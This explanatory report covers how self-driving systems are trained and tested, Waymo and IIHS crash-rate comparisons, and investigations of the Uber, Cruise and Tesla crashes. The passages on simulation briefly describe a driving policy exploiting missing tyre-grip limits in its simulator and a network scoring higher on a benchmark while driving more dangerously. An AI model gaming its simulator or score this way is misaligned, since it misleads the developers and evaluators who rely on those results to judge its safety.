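Rowe and colleagues then tested the student on HUGSIM, a simulator that reconstructs real streets from recordings. The student scored 38.5, while a network of the same design that had imitated human drivers scored 35.7. With a simpler design, the gap was larger, at 33.2 to 20.7. When the researchers stopped matching the internal descriptions in the third step, the simpler network's score fell from 33.2 to 18.5.

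In the most difficult scenes, however, the imitating network scored 32.5 and the self-play network 21.6. The researchers found that the imitating network tended to drive fast, which happened to carry it past aggressive vehicles, whereas the self-play network gave way and often got stuck. When they hit something, the imitating network was travelling at 5.3 metres a second on average and the self-play network at 2.0. A network can therefore score higher on the benchmark while driving more dangerously.

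These tests used pictures of real streets, but no real car. The simulator also omits debris, unusual obstacles, weather and changes in lighting, as Rowe and colleagues acknowledge, so the student never practiced responding to them.

### Imitation first, reinforcement learning second

A network that first imitates people can skip the stage of random crashes, and it starts out driving much as other road users expect. In *Imitation Is Not Enough* (2023), Lu, Fu and colleagues added reinforcement learning to imitation to make driving more robust in difficult situations.

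A recent example is *ExploreVLA* (Sheng, Ye and colleagues, 2026), from the engineering company Bosch and the University of Wisconsin–Madison. The network first learned to predict a human driver's path and the next camera images. In the second stage, it proposed several different paths for the same recorded scene. A program scored each path for collisions, progress and comfort, and the training made paths with above-average scores more likely.

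Suppose that four paths score 95, 90, 85 and 30. Their average is 75 and their standard deviation is about 26, so their relative scores are:

- (95 − 75)/26 ≈ 0.8
- (90 − 75)/26 ≈ 0.6
- (85 − 75)/26 ≈ 0.4
- (30 − 75)/26 ≈ −1.7

Training shifts the network a little towards the first three paths and strongly away from the fourth. Nobody has to drive any of them, so the bad one does no harm.

Sheng and colleagues also gave a bonus for unfamiliar paths. If the network was very uncertain about what the camera would show along a path, they took this as a sign that its training contained little like that path. Only paths scoring above 90 could get the bonus, so unfamiliar paths that led to a crash did not receive it.

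On NAVSIM, the network scored 88.50 after imitation, 90.19 after reinforcement learning with the ordinary score, and 90.36 when a bonus for novelty was added. Reinforcement learning clearly helped, but the bonus added only 0.17 points, which could be chance. The improvement was also measured with the same kind of score that the network was trained to maximise. Sheng and colleagues concede that training on fixed recordings gives the network few opportunities to practise recovering from its own mistakes.

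### Generated video and the limits of simulators

The part of ExploreVLA that predicts camera pictures is a simple world model, a network that has learned how a scene changes when the car acts. Larger world models can generate a whole drive as video. A developer supplies a few seconds of recorded video and a series of steering and speed commands, and the model produces the pictures that might follow. GAIA-1, an early example, also accepts written descriptions. Such a model can in principle show the debris, rain and low sun that are missing from a world of boxes, without an artist building each object.

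A world model's weakness is that it learns from recordings, which are mostly of ordinary driving. Sheng and colleagues found that their world model generally became less certain as a path moved further from what the human driver had done. A policy that learns by trial and error tries those unfamiliar paths. If the model was never trained on a recording of a car swerving round a pedestrian at 50 km/h, it may generate a video that looks convincing but shows the pedestrian reacting in a way no person would.

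A policy can also exploit errors in a simulator's physics. In the early Tartu experiments, the cars took sharp bends at speeds that would be impossible on a real road, because the simulator set no limit on tyre grip. The researchers then added a limit and varied each car's response to steering and acceleration by up to 10 per cent, without including the variation in the policy's inputs. Policies trained without this variation steered too much or too little in CARLA, another simulator, and made no meaningful progress. A real car differs from the training simulator in many more ways than CARLA does.

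A simulator also leaves out whatever its builders did not think to include. Wu, Rangesh and colleagues (2026), in *TerraZero*, criticise Gigaflow for omitting construction zones, groups of crashed vehicles, cars parked at the kerb and jaywalking pedestrians. Their own simulator, built at the company Applied Intuition, adds all of these. They have an interest in stressing a rival's omissions, but Cusumano-Towner and colleagues also describe Gigaflow's world as having no scripted situations. They add that perception would have to be modelled much more closely before a real car could use the method.

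### How new software reaches the road

Because no simulator is complete, a new version that scores well in simulation still needs more testing. Engineers can next run it on recordings of real drives and compare its decisions with those of the old version. If the two disagree once every 10,000 miles, to use an invented figure, a million recorded miles yield about 100 disagreements, few enough for people to examine one by one.

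Such a replay is an open-loop test, so it cannot show how other road users would have responded to the new version. For example, in the nuPlan benchmark, another simulator based on recorded drives, four of the Gigaflow policy's 15 collisions involved pedestrians who kept walking straight into a car that had stopped or was trying to avoid them.

Tests with safety drivers come next, since real people do react. The company can then let a small number of cars drive without them before it extends the new version to the rest of the fleet. Suppose that a new version has a fault and that 30 cars try it for 30 days, each driving 100 miles a day. They cover 90,000 miles:

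| Fault causes a crash once every | Expected crashes in the trial | Chance that the trial reveals nothing | Crashes per day in a fleet of 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 miles | 9 | About 1 in 8,000 | 30 |
| 1,000,000 miles | 0.09 | 91% | 0.3 |

A staged release therefore catches frequent faults while few people are exposed to them, but a rare fault will probably go unnoticed until the whole fleet has the new software. Companies can also look for near misses, which are more common than crashes, and can introduce new roads and weather separately from new software. They can also reverse an expansion, as Waymo did when it withdrew from American freeways.

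According to Waymo's published account of its training, the company retrains the software outside the car, using corrected fleet records, and tests it before release. The account describes no step in which a taxi changes its own policy while driving. If that is the whole process, a taxi that brakes too late in some unusual situation will keep doing so in that situation until the company releases a correction.

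This evidence covers only one developer. Learning on board is technically possible, since the Twizy retrained its own network at the roadside in 2018. But a taxi that did the same between trips would carry its next passenger with a policy that had passed none of these tests. The cars would also gradually diverge, so testing one would no longer show how the others behave.

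## Crash rates of driverless fleets

A trial with 30 cars will usually miss a rare fault, but a fleet of thousands drives far enough for researchers to count its crashes and compare them with those of human drivers. The crash count reflects factors that the simulators and sensor tests left out, such as how real people react to the car. The main difficulty is finding a fair human crash rate for the comparison.

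Nearly all the public evidence concerns Waymo, which regularly publishes how far its cars drive with nobody at the wheel. The company has about 3,000 cars. Its fleet was driving more than 4 million miles a week in March 2026 (Waymo, 2026) and served 14 cities by September 2026 (Compton, 2026).

### Making the two counts comparable

A crash rate is the number of crashes divided by the miles driven. Human and driverless rates are comparable only if they cover the same kinds of crash on the same kinds of road.

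Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road-safety regulator, has required companies to report their automated cars' crashes under its Standing General Order. Until June 2025 they had to report almost any contact. Waymo estimates that both vehicles' velocities changed by less than 1 mile an hour in 41 per cent of its reported collisions, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. People rarely call the police about such a minor bump. NHTSA estimates that about a third of injury crashes and more than half of crashes that only damage property are missing from police records.

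Researchers can reduce this mismatch by counting only crashes that injure someone or inflate an airbag, because people are more likely to report them. They can also raise the crash rate for human drivers to account for unreported crashes. If the police record only 68 of every 100 injury crashes, a recorded rate of 2 per million miles implies a true rate of 2 ÷ 0.68, or about 2.9.

A tow is an unreliable sign of a serious crash, because companies often tow a car that cannot continue driving itself, even when the damage is light. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found 791 reported crashes in which only the automated car needed a tow, and 159 in which the other vehicle did.

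A driverless fleet's crash rate counts the fleet's own crashed vehicles, so the human rate used for comparison must also count crashed vehicles rather than crashes. If two human drivers each travel 100 miles and then hit each other, there is one crash per 200 miles but one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. In 2022 American police recorded 1.9 crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles. Comparing a fleet with the lower number would make it look about 1.8 times as dangerous as it is.

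Finally, the comparison has to account for where each group drives. In an invented example, a city's human drivers have 6 crashes per million miles in the centre and 2 in the suburbs, and do a fifth of their driving in the centre, so they average 2.8. A taxi fleet that does four-fifths of its driving in the centre and has 3 crashes per million miles seems to do worse, with a rate 7 per cent higher. But human drivers who split their miles as the taxis do would average 5.2, and the fleet's rate is 42 per cent lower than that. Waymo adjusts its human benchmark in this way, and excludes freeways and non-passenger vehicles from it.

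### Waymo's own count

In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo (2025) applied this approach to 56.7 million driverless miles through January 2025. Waymo's cars had significantly fewer crashes than the human benchmark in all three categories: crashes that caused any injury, crashes that set off an airbag, and crashes that caused serious injury or death.

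The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at junctions. Those that caused injuries were 96 per cent less frequent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval (the range of true reductions that fit the crash count reasonably well) of 87 to 99 per cent. Those in which an airbag inflated were 91 per cent less frequent (76 to 98). Injury crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists also fell significantly, as did single-vehicle crashes and secondary crashes, which follow from an earlier collision. None of the 11 crash types increased significantly.

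Waymo's safety page has since extended the count to 271.3 million rider-only miles, through June 2026. These are the injury crashes per million miles, including the correction for unreported human crashes:

| Area | Million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% |
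| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% |
| All | 271.3 | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

Waymo's crash rate varies much less between cities than the human benchmark does. The reduction looks larger in San Francisco than in Phoenix because the human benchmark is more than three times as high in San Francisco, not because the cars crash less there. Without the correction for unreported crashes, the overall reduction would be 74 per cent instead of 82.

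The reduction also differs a great deal by type of crash. Over the 271.3 million miles, the numbers of injury crashes were:

| Type of crash | Expected of human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at a junction | 404 | 15 |
| One vehicle into the back of another | 169 | 88 |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 |
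| Secondary crash | 55 | 23 |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 |

Nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes involve one vehicle running into the back of another. The improvement is smallest for these crashes, probably because a car can do little about the driver behind it.

Waymo reports 95 per cent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death over the same distance, a reduction of 55 crashes. Those figures imply three crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. A count of three is consistent with a true average from 0.6 to 8.8, so the reduction could be between 85 and 99 per cent.

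Waymo takes the severity of these crashes from police reports, and marks a case as unknown if it cannot get the report before publication. Reports are most likely to be missing for the latest months. But even if three more crashes turned out to be serious, the reduction would still be about 90 per cent.

### The insurers' count

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, published a separate comparison in July 2026. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the companies' descriptions of their crashes and asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors and no well-known company's name. They did this instead of estimating how many human crashes go unreported, as Waymo had.

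The researchers started with 1,692 reports from July 2021 to December 2024. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents. They then excluded incidents that happened off public roads, were not real crashes or took place while a person was driving, along with two that had no usable description, which left 736. They judged that a reasonable person would or might have reported 159 of these. Of those 159, 64 involved Waymo's driverless fleet, which had covered about 50 million miles.

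Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles. Human drivers in the same urban areas, excluding freeways, had 4.06 crashes known to the police per million miles. Waymo's rate was 68 per cent lower, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 60 to 75 per cent. Its injury crash rate was 81 per cent lower.

The result depends on which crashes are counted. Of the 736 crashes in the sample, 372 involved Waymo cars with no human driver. Counting all 372 gives 7.4 crashes per million miles, and the cars would appear to have a crash rate 83 per cent higher than that of human drivers.

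Teoh and colleagues acknowledge that their sorting of crashes into reportable and not reportable is subjective. As a check, they looked for mentions of police involvement in the company's reports, and found them for 68 per cent of the crashes they had classed as reportable and 16 per cent of the others. Jang had a language model apply similar written rules to a comparable set of crashes, and it classed 26.8 per cent as reportable or possibly reportable, compared with 21.6 per cent in the IIHS sorting. If reportable crashes of Waymo's driverless cars increased by the same proportion, their rate would be about 61 per cent below the human rate instead of 68 per cent.

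The IIHS result also helps explain the rear-end crashes. In two-vehicle crashes, driverless Waymo cars ran into the vehicle ahead twice, a rate 91 per cent below that of human drivers. Another vehicle ran into the back of a Waymo car 13 times. This was 40 per cent below the rate for human-driven cars, but the confidence interval ranged from a 65 per cent reduction to a 3 per cent increase.

Smaller categories contain too few crashes for firm conclusions. The rate of crashes with cyclists was 19 per cent higher than for human drivers, but this was based on three crashes. The overall rate in Austin was 3 or 4 per cent higher than for human drivers, based on two crashes.

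### Tesla, Zoox and the Chinese fleets

Teoh and colleagues could not calculate a crash rate for any company except Waymo. The federal order requires companies to report crashes but not mileage, and IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains that the other companies do not volunteer their mileage in usable form. The study attributes 50 reportable or possibly reportable crashes to Cruise, a General Motors company that stopped driverless operations in October 2023, and 10 to Zoox, owned by Amazon. These totals include crashes with a safety driver on board. They can't be used to judge safety without mileage, because ten crashes over 50 million miles would be a far better record than ten over 500,000.

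Tesla's robotaxi service began in Austin in June 2025, after the study period ended, with an employee in the front passenger seat who could stop the car. A fair crash rate for Tesla would therefore need separate crash counts and mileages for trips with and without such an employee. The same applies to Zoox, which opened its service to the public in Las Vegas in September 2025 and has also tested cars with safety drivers.

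Baidu, Pony.ai and WeRide run driverless taxis in China. The American reporting order does not cover their crashes there, and none of the comparisons above includes them. Comparing these fleets with human drivers requires a full list of crashes, the mileage driven without a person in charge, and police records for human drivers on the same roads, so a company's published totals of rides or kilometres are not enough.

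Jang compared the mix of crash types in driverless and human driving to assess every American operator without using mileage. The share of crashes that involved only one vehicle was 0.19 to 0.56 times as large for driverless cars as for human drivers, depending on how he defined a reportable crash. In the more serious rear-end crashes, the driverless car was about an eighth as likely to be behind as in front. Leaving out the dominant operator hardly changed that ratio but made its confidence interval very wide. The method cannot replace mileage, because a company could have the same mix of crashes as Waymo and still crash ten times as often.

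Teoh and colleagues recommend that regulators require companies to report monthly mileage for each location, split by whether a person supervised the car. They also want companies to stop blacking out whole crash descriptions.

### How many miles it takes to show a low death rate

Deaths matter most but are the hardest outcome to compare because they are rare. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* explained in 2020 that 6 million miles were enough to detect moderate or large differences in minor collisions, but that detecting differences in severe collisions would take many more miles.

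Kalra and Paddock's estimate of hundreds of millions of miles, in *Driving to safety* (2016), comes from a short calculation. Suppose that human drivers cause *r* deaths per mile and that a driverless fleet is exactly as dangerous. The chance that it drives *n* miles without a death is:

(1 − *r*)ⁿ

To show with 95 per cent confidence that the fleet is no worse than people, it must drive so far without a death that an equally dangerous fleet would have only a 5 per cent chance of doing the same. Solving for *n* gives:

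*n* = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − *r*) ≈ 3 ÷ *r*

With the rate Kalra and Paddock used, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, *n* is 275 million miles. Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles by the end of June 2026. At 4 million miles a week, it would have passed 275 million in early July.

But the formula assumes that nobody has died, and at least two people have died in crashes involving driverless Waymo cars. In January 2025, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a row of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo car, and killed a person in another vehicle. In September 2025, a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, ran into the back of a Waymo car, and another driver then hit him.

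Each death raises the mileage needed. The second column below uses the national death rate. The third uses the rate for human drivers from the IIHS study, in which 4,895 drivers were involved in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles.

| Fatal crashes so far, one death in each | Miles needed, national death rate | Miles needed, local rate of involvement |
|---|---|---|
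| 0 | 275 million | 136 million |
| 1 | 435 million | 215 million |
| 2 | 578 million | 286 million |

The local rate is the better match for Waymo, because it counts every vehicle in a fatal crash, regardless of fault, and leaves out freeways. At that rate, human drivers would have been involved in about six fatal crashes over 271.3 million miles. The chance of two or fewer is 6.3 per cent, slightly above the usual 5 per cent threshold for statistical significance. With no further fatal crashes, the chance would fall to 5 per cent at 286 million miles, which Waymo would have reached about a month later. The comparison is still rough, because the human rate includes suburbs and fast roads where Waymo's cars rarely go.

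Excluding crashes that other drivers caused from only the driverless count would bias the comparison, because the human statistics include blameless drivers too. A Los Angeles crash in July 2026, after the latest count ended, shows how little a car's own driving may contribute to a crash. According to ABC7 San Francisco's *Woman critically injured in 2-car crash involving Waymo vehicle in Southern California* (2026), Waymo said that a car struck a pedestrian, swerved into the opposite lane and hit the Waymo vehicle. Waymo rates the severity of such a chain of collisions by the worst injury to anyone in it.

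Showing that a fleet is no worse than people is also much easier than measuring its death rate. Estimating the rate to within 20 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence, requires about (1.96 ÷ 0.2)², or 96, deaths. At the national human rate, 96 deaths would occur over 8.8 billion miles. Waymo's fleet, at 4 million miles a week, would take 42 years to drive that far, and it would have to drive further if its cars are safer than people.

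Waymo does not publish a separate death rate because it considers its mileage too low for a significant result. It points to a simulation of fatal human crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence, but Waymo ran the simulation itself, and the simulation could not include new kinds of fatal crash that only driverless cars might cause.

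### Company authorship

Waymo employees wrote the papers behind the company's figures and chose which crashes to include. For example, they leave out any crash in which nothing touched the Waymo car, even if its behaviour may have contributed. This is reasonable because police statistics do not count untouched vehicles either. But if a Waymo car stops suddenly and two cars behind it collide with each other, the comparison omits that crash.

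The company replies that the papers were peer-reviewed and that anyone can download the data and repeat the calculation. The IIHS study is a stronger answer, because outsiders reached a similar conclusion by another method. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) called it independent, and the insurers who fund the institute have good reason to want accurate crash rates. Two of the study's three authors had earlier worked with Waymo researchers to write a checklist for such studies, but that does not give them a stake in the result.

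Both counts still depend on mileage and crash descriptions supplied by Waymo. But Waymo's injury rate would equal the human rate only if the company had driven less than a fifth of the distance it claims.

The companies' crash descriptions are a greater concern. Working from them, Jang's language model identified the automated car as the striking vehicle in only 7 of the 26 crashes where recorded contact points showed that it was. The descriptions also omitted the airbag in 18 per cent of the crashes where one had inflated. The findings about who hit whom are therefore more open to doubt than the overall reduction in crashes.

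### Empty cars

Robotaxis often drive empty on their way to a passenger or a charging station. An empty car has no occupants to injure, so it can have fewer injury crashes without driving any better. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, an American campaign group, raised this objection in a letter in early 2026.

Crashes of driverless cars injure people less often partly because some of the cars are empty. In the IIHS study, 31 of the 64 Waymo cars were empty, and 81 per cent of the empty cars' crashes caused only property damage, compared with 55 per cent for occupied cars. Jang found that someone was injured in 28 per cent of the more serious driverless crashes, but in 44 per cent of those with people in the driverless car. The figure for human drivers was 66 per cent, so empty cars explained about 42 per cent of the gap between driverless and human-driven cars.

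Waymo replies that its figures cover injuries to everyone involved, including pedestrians and people in other vehicles, and that airbags inflate whether or not anybody is in the car. Over 271.3 million miles, crashes in which an airbag inflated in any vehicle were 82 per cent less frequent than for human drivers, the same reduction as for injuries. The IIHS's overall figure of 68 per cent includes crashes without injuries, so it depends less on how many people were in the car.

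If every Waymo car had carried people, and injuries had risen in the proportion that Jang found, the rate over 271.3 million miles can be roughly estimated to rise from 0.67 to about 1.05 per million miles, which is still 72 per cent below the benchmark.

Empty trips also add traffic, which Teoh and colleagues warn could reduce or even reverse the benefit to the public. On Waymo's figures, though, injury crashes would increase only if the taxis drove more than five miles for each mile of human driving they replaced.

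### The choice of human benchmark

The average crash rate for human drivers includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone, and many who drive old cars, so beating it does not show that a driverless car is safer than a sober, attentive person in a new one. Waymo and the IIHS both reply that these are the drivers on the road. The average is the right benchmark for judging what happens when driverless taxis replace some of them. A passenger choosing between Waymo and a careful taxi driver needs a comparison with careful drivers.

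The age of the human-driven cars used for comparison seems to make little difference. Waymo cites a study with the insurer Swiss Re covering about 25 million miles, in which injury claims for Waymo's cars were 92 per cent lower than for all human-driven cars and 90 per cent lower than for recent models.

Driverless cars are harder to compare with professional drivers. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared driverless cars in San Francisco with human drivers for Uber and other ride-hailing services. It found crash rates of 14 to 64 per million miles across the human and automated groups. The data included only about a million miles by Waymo's driverless cars, and the sources did not all count the same kinds of crash. Waymo says no public source reports both the mileage of ride-hailing drivers and their crashes across a wide range of severities.

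Geography has a larger effect. For San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the IIHS's is 1.27. The correction for unreported crashes accounts for part of the gap. Most of the rest is probably because the IIHS included Oakland and the surrounding towns, while Waymo gives more weight to the dense districts where its taxis drive. This also helps to explain why the IIHS found only a 35 per cent reduction in all reportable crashes there. Waymo's latest injury crash rate in San Francisco is still 47 per cent below the IIHS's benchmark.

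### Restricted driving conditions

Waymo chooses where and when its cars drive. Both studies exclude freeways, so they have no bearing on the freeway ban of November 2026. The cities in the count get hardly any snow, unlike Denver, where Waymo opened its service to the public in September 2026. Nearly half of the Waymo crashes in the IIHS study happened on roads with speed limits of 25 miles an hour or less, compared with 8 per cent of human drivers' crashes.

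Waymo's location adjustment partly addresses this problem by comparing the cars with people driving in the same districts. It cannot account for the time of day, because the human mileage data are annual averages. It also does not account for bad weather on particular days. If a company takes its taxis off the road during a flood, the benchmark still includes the people who keep driving.

Night driving may put the taxis at a disadvantage in this comparison. Human crash rates are generally higher late at night, and 41 per cent of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study happened in the dark, compared with 27 per cent of human drivers' crashes. Without separate mileage figures for day and night, nobody can tell how far this offsets the taxis' easier roads and weather.

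### Software changes during the count

Waymo's crash rate is an average over every version of its software since driverless service began, so it may not describe the version on the road today. Waymo replies that recent driving dominates the total mileage, which is largely true, since more than a third of the 271.3 million miles came in the first half of 2026. The results have also been fairly stable, with injury crashes 82 per cent below the benchmark after both 170 million and 271.3 million miles.

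A stable average could still hide one bad version. Suppose a version drives for a month, or about 17 million miles. At the fleet's usual rate, it would have 0.19 crashes with serious injuries on average. A version five times as dangerous would average about one, but would still have a 38 per cent chance of having none. Counting all injury crashes would reveal the problem much sooner, because the fleet normally has about 12 a month and such a version would have nearly 60. But a fault that made only the rare, severe crashes more common could go unnoticed for months.

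Changes of vehicle raise the same problem. The latest figures end in June 2026, before the Ojai went into wide service.

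## Crash investigations, recalls and driving bans

To prevent crashes, engineers need to know how earlier ones happened, which a fleet's crash rate doesn't show. Self-driving cars are easier to investigate than most vehicles because they record what their sensors measured, how the software classified it and which commands followed. With these recordings, investigators can sometimes trace a failure to the hundredth of a second. But they can't tell from one crash how common the failure is, because that depends on how often other cars handled the same situation well.

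### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a Volvo XC90, was running Uber's software with a safety driver at the wheel. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash from the car's data. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), is still the most detailed official account of a fatal self-driving crash.

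The road was dry, street lamps were on, and nothing blocked the view. The car's radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, from about 107 metres away. At 44 miles an hour, braking at 7 m/s² would have stopped the car in 28 metres. The software therefore had almost four times the distance it needed, but it used most of that distance trying to work out what she was:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
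|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Straight on in the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and straight on in the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Straight on in the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
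| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The sensors tracked her until the impact, but the software failed to predict her path. Whenever it changed her classification, it stopped using her earlier positions. That left it without a speed or direction for her, so it usually treated her as stationary. When it classified her as a vehicle or bicycle for long enough, it assumed she would travel along her lane, as most vehicles and bicycles do. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and its designers had not allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

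At 1.5 seconds, the planner generated a path around her to the right, assuming she would stay where she was. She kept walking, and 0.3 seconds later the path was no longer possible.

The car was then about 22 metres from her, going by its recorded speeds, and would have had to brake at more than 8 m/s² to stop in time. Uber had limited automatic braking to 7 m/s². When a situation called for more than that, the software delayed braking for one second, or until the safety driver took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. It did not alert the driver when the delay began. Uber had added the delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently and unnecessarily.

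The car travelled about 19 of the 22 metres during the delay. The software then sounded an alarm and started to slow the car gently, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make an unavoidable crash less severe. The car hit the woman at 39 miles an hour.

Removing the delay would not have been enough by itself, because Uber also limited how quickly braking could build up, to 5 m/s² of extra deceleration each second. If the car had started braking 1.2 seconds before impact under that limit, it would still have hit her at about 35 miles an hour. Under the limit Uber adopted after the crash, 20 m/s² each second, it would have hit her at about 23 miles an hour, with roughly a third of the energy of the actual impact. These figures assume she was still in the car's path, although a slower car would also have given her more time to get across.

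Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking might have prevented the crash, but it switched off whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo simulated 20 versions of the woman's movements for the investigators. With its system on, the car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 miles an hour in the other three. Volvo assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so the real result could have been worse.

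### The failure of supervision in Tempe

The safety driver was streaming a television show on her phone. She spent 34 per cent of the 31.5 minutes that the car was moving on public roads looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put the phone. She last looked down 6 seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. A police officer who later drove the same car towards the site at night could see, from 194 metres away, a colleague standing in for the pedestrian. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the pedestrian or at least to hit her more slowly.

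Investigators named the driver's distraction as the probable cause, but also blamed Uber for creating the conditions for it. Test cars had carried two people until the autumn of 2017, when Uber gave both jobs to one person so it could run more cars. Managers seldom checked the recordings from the in-car cameras, but between April 2017 and February 2018 they caught 18 drivers breaking the rule against phones. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this driver's recordings, and in late 2017 she had received a reward for her performance.

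She had driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode, and Uber's cars had driven it about 50,000 times. That record made the car look safer than it was. The route was 11.2 miles long, so those trips covered about 560,000 miles. Driving that far without killing anyone shows, with 95 per cent confidence, only that the death rate was below about one per 190,000 miles, which is some 450 times the American average for human drivers.

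The software failed in a common situation. Uber's drivers told investigators that they routinely met people crossing away from crosswalks, and their training included such encounters. The company knew about the hazard but relied on the safety driver to deal with it.

After the crash, Uber changed the software so that it kept an object's earlier positions when it reclassified the object, allowed for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, and braked without the one-second delay. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new version recognised the woman from 88 metres away and started braking more than 4 seconds before the original moment of impact. That is good evidence that the changes addressed this failure, but the engineers already knew which crash the software had to avoid. When testing resumed in December 2018, Uber limited the cars to a one-mile loop and 25 miles an hour, with two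 people in each car. It reported no increase in false alarms, but had not shown that this would hold at 45 miles an hour.

### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a Nissan driven by a human hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her for 20 feet. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the timelines from two investigations that Cruise commissioned, one by a law firm and one by the engineering consultancy Exponent.

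The woman was crossing against the signal. While she was in the taxi's lane, it accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 miles an hour, because its software correctly predicted that she would be out of the lane before it arrived. She then stopped in the next lane, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. From then on, the main events were as follows, with times measured from the taxi's own impact:

- 4.8 seconds before: the software's predicted paths for the Nissan and the woman were consistent with a collision, but it did not consider that the two might hit each other.
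- 2.9 seconds before: the Nissan hit her. A camera on the taxi recorded it.
- 2.0 seconds before: the software lost track of her, and afterwards it recognised her only intermittently.
- 0.78 seconds before: she entered the taxi's lane, 6.6 metres ahead of it. Braking at once would have avoided her completely.
- 0.25 seconds before: the software sent commands to steer and brake, because something was occupying the road ahead.
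- Impact: the taxi hit her at 18.6 miles an hour and a front wheel ran over her.
- 1.78 seconds after: the taxi came to a stop.
- 1.83 seconds after: it started moving again.

The taxi moved off because its software had wrongly registered a side collision, after which it was designed to pull over out of traffic to a minimal risk condition. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* lists three technical errors that Exponent found: the software did not detect where the woman was, misidentified which part of the car had hit her, and had the car's location wrong. Just before the impact, the bodywork had hidden much of her from the lidars, so the software had poor data on her position.

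A camera on the left side showed her feet and lower legs throughout. The software detected the legs briefly but did not classify or track them. A front wheel was spinning against the resistance of her body, and the software stopped the taxi only because it treated the spinning as a vehicle fault. Otherwise, the taxi might have dragged her for up to 100 feet. Remote staff connected within 5 seconds, but the taxi was already pulling over by then.

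How much better a human driver would have done depends on the part of the crash. In the technical analysis that Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator, Exponent estimates that a typical driver takes up to 1.5 seconds to respond to an obvious hazard straight ahead, and 2 to 3 seconds to respond to an unexpected one at night. Someone who reacted only when the woman entered the lane would therefore have hit her too. Koopman objects that some drivers would have slowed down earlier, on seeing a person stranded in traffic a few feet away, and points out that California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk. The car's second movement is much less disputed. Exponent itself accepts that an attentive driver would have known about the impact and would not have driven on without checking.

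Pulling over is sensible after most minor collisions, and critics had attacked Cruise for leaving stalled cars in the road. But the designers had in effect assumed that the software would know where everyone was after a crash. Koopman recommends that the car wait briefly for a remote worker before it moves. This would block a lane for a minute or so, which seems minor compared with the harm the car did by pulling over.

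Cruise said this was the first pedestrian injury involving one of its cars in more than 5 million miles. One injury in 5 million miles is consistent with a true rate anywhere from one in 900,000 miles to one in 200 million. The crash exposed a serious design fault, but a single injury is too few to show whether Cruise's cars injured pedestrians unusually often.

The aftermath also showed how much outsiders depend on the company for evidence. Cruise's first two written reports to the federal regulator, NHTSA, left out the dragging, and the video it showed journalists ended before the dragging began. A crash database built from those reports would have recorded an injury in a crash started by a hit-and-run driver, but not the pull-over manoeuvre. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October, partly because Cruise had not told it about the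 manoeuvre. In November, Cruise recalled 950 vehicles.

### A supervised Tesla in low sun

In November 2023, a Tesla Model Y using the company's supervised "Full Self-Driving" software hit and killed a pedestrian on a motorway near Rimrock, Arizona, in the glare of a low sun. After this and three other crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2024 into whether the software could detect poor visibility and respond suitably. The investigation covered about 2.4 million Teslas.

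No public record of this crash is nearly as detailed as the NTSB's table for Tempe. It is therefore unclear whether glare hid the pedestrian from the cameras completely or the software had some sign of her and gave it too little weight. The crash does not prove that a lidar would have saved her.

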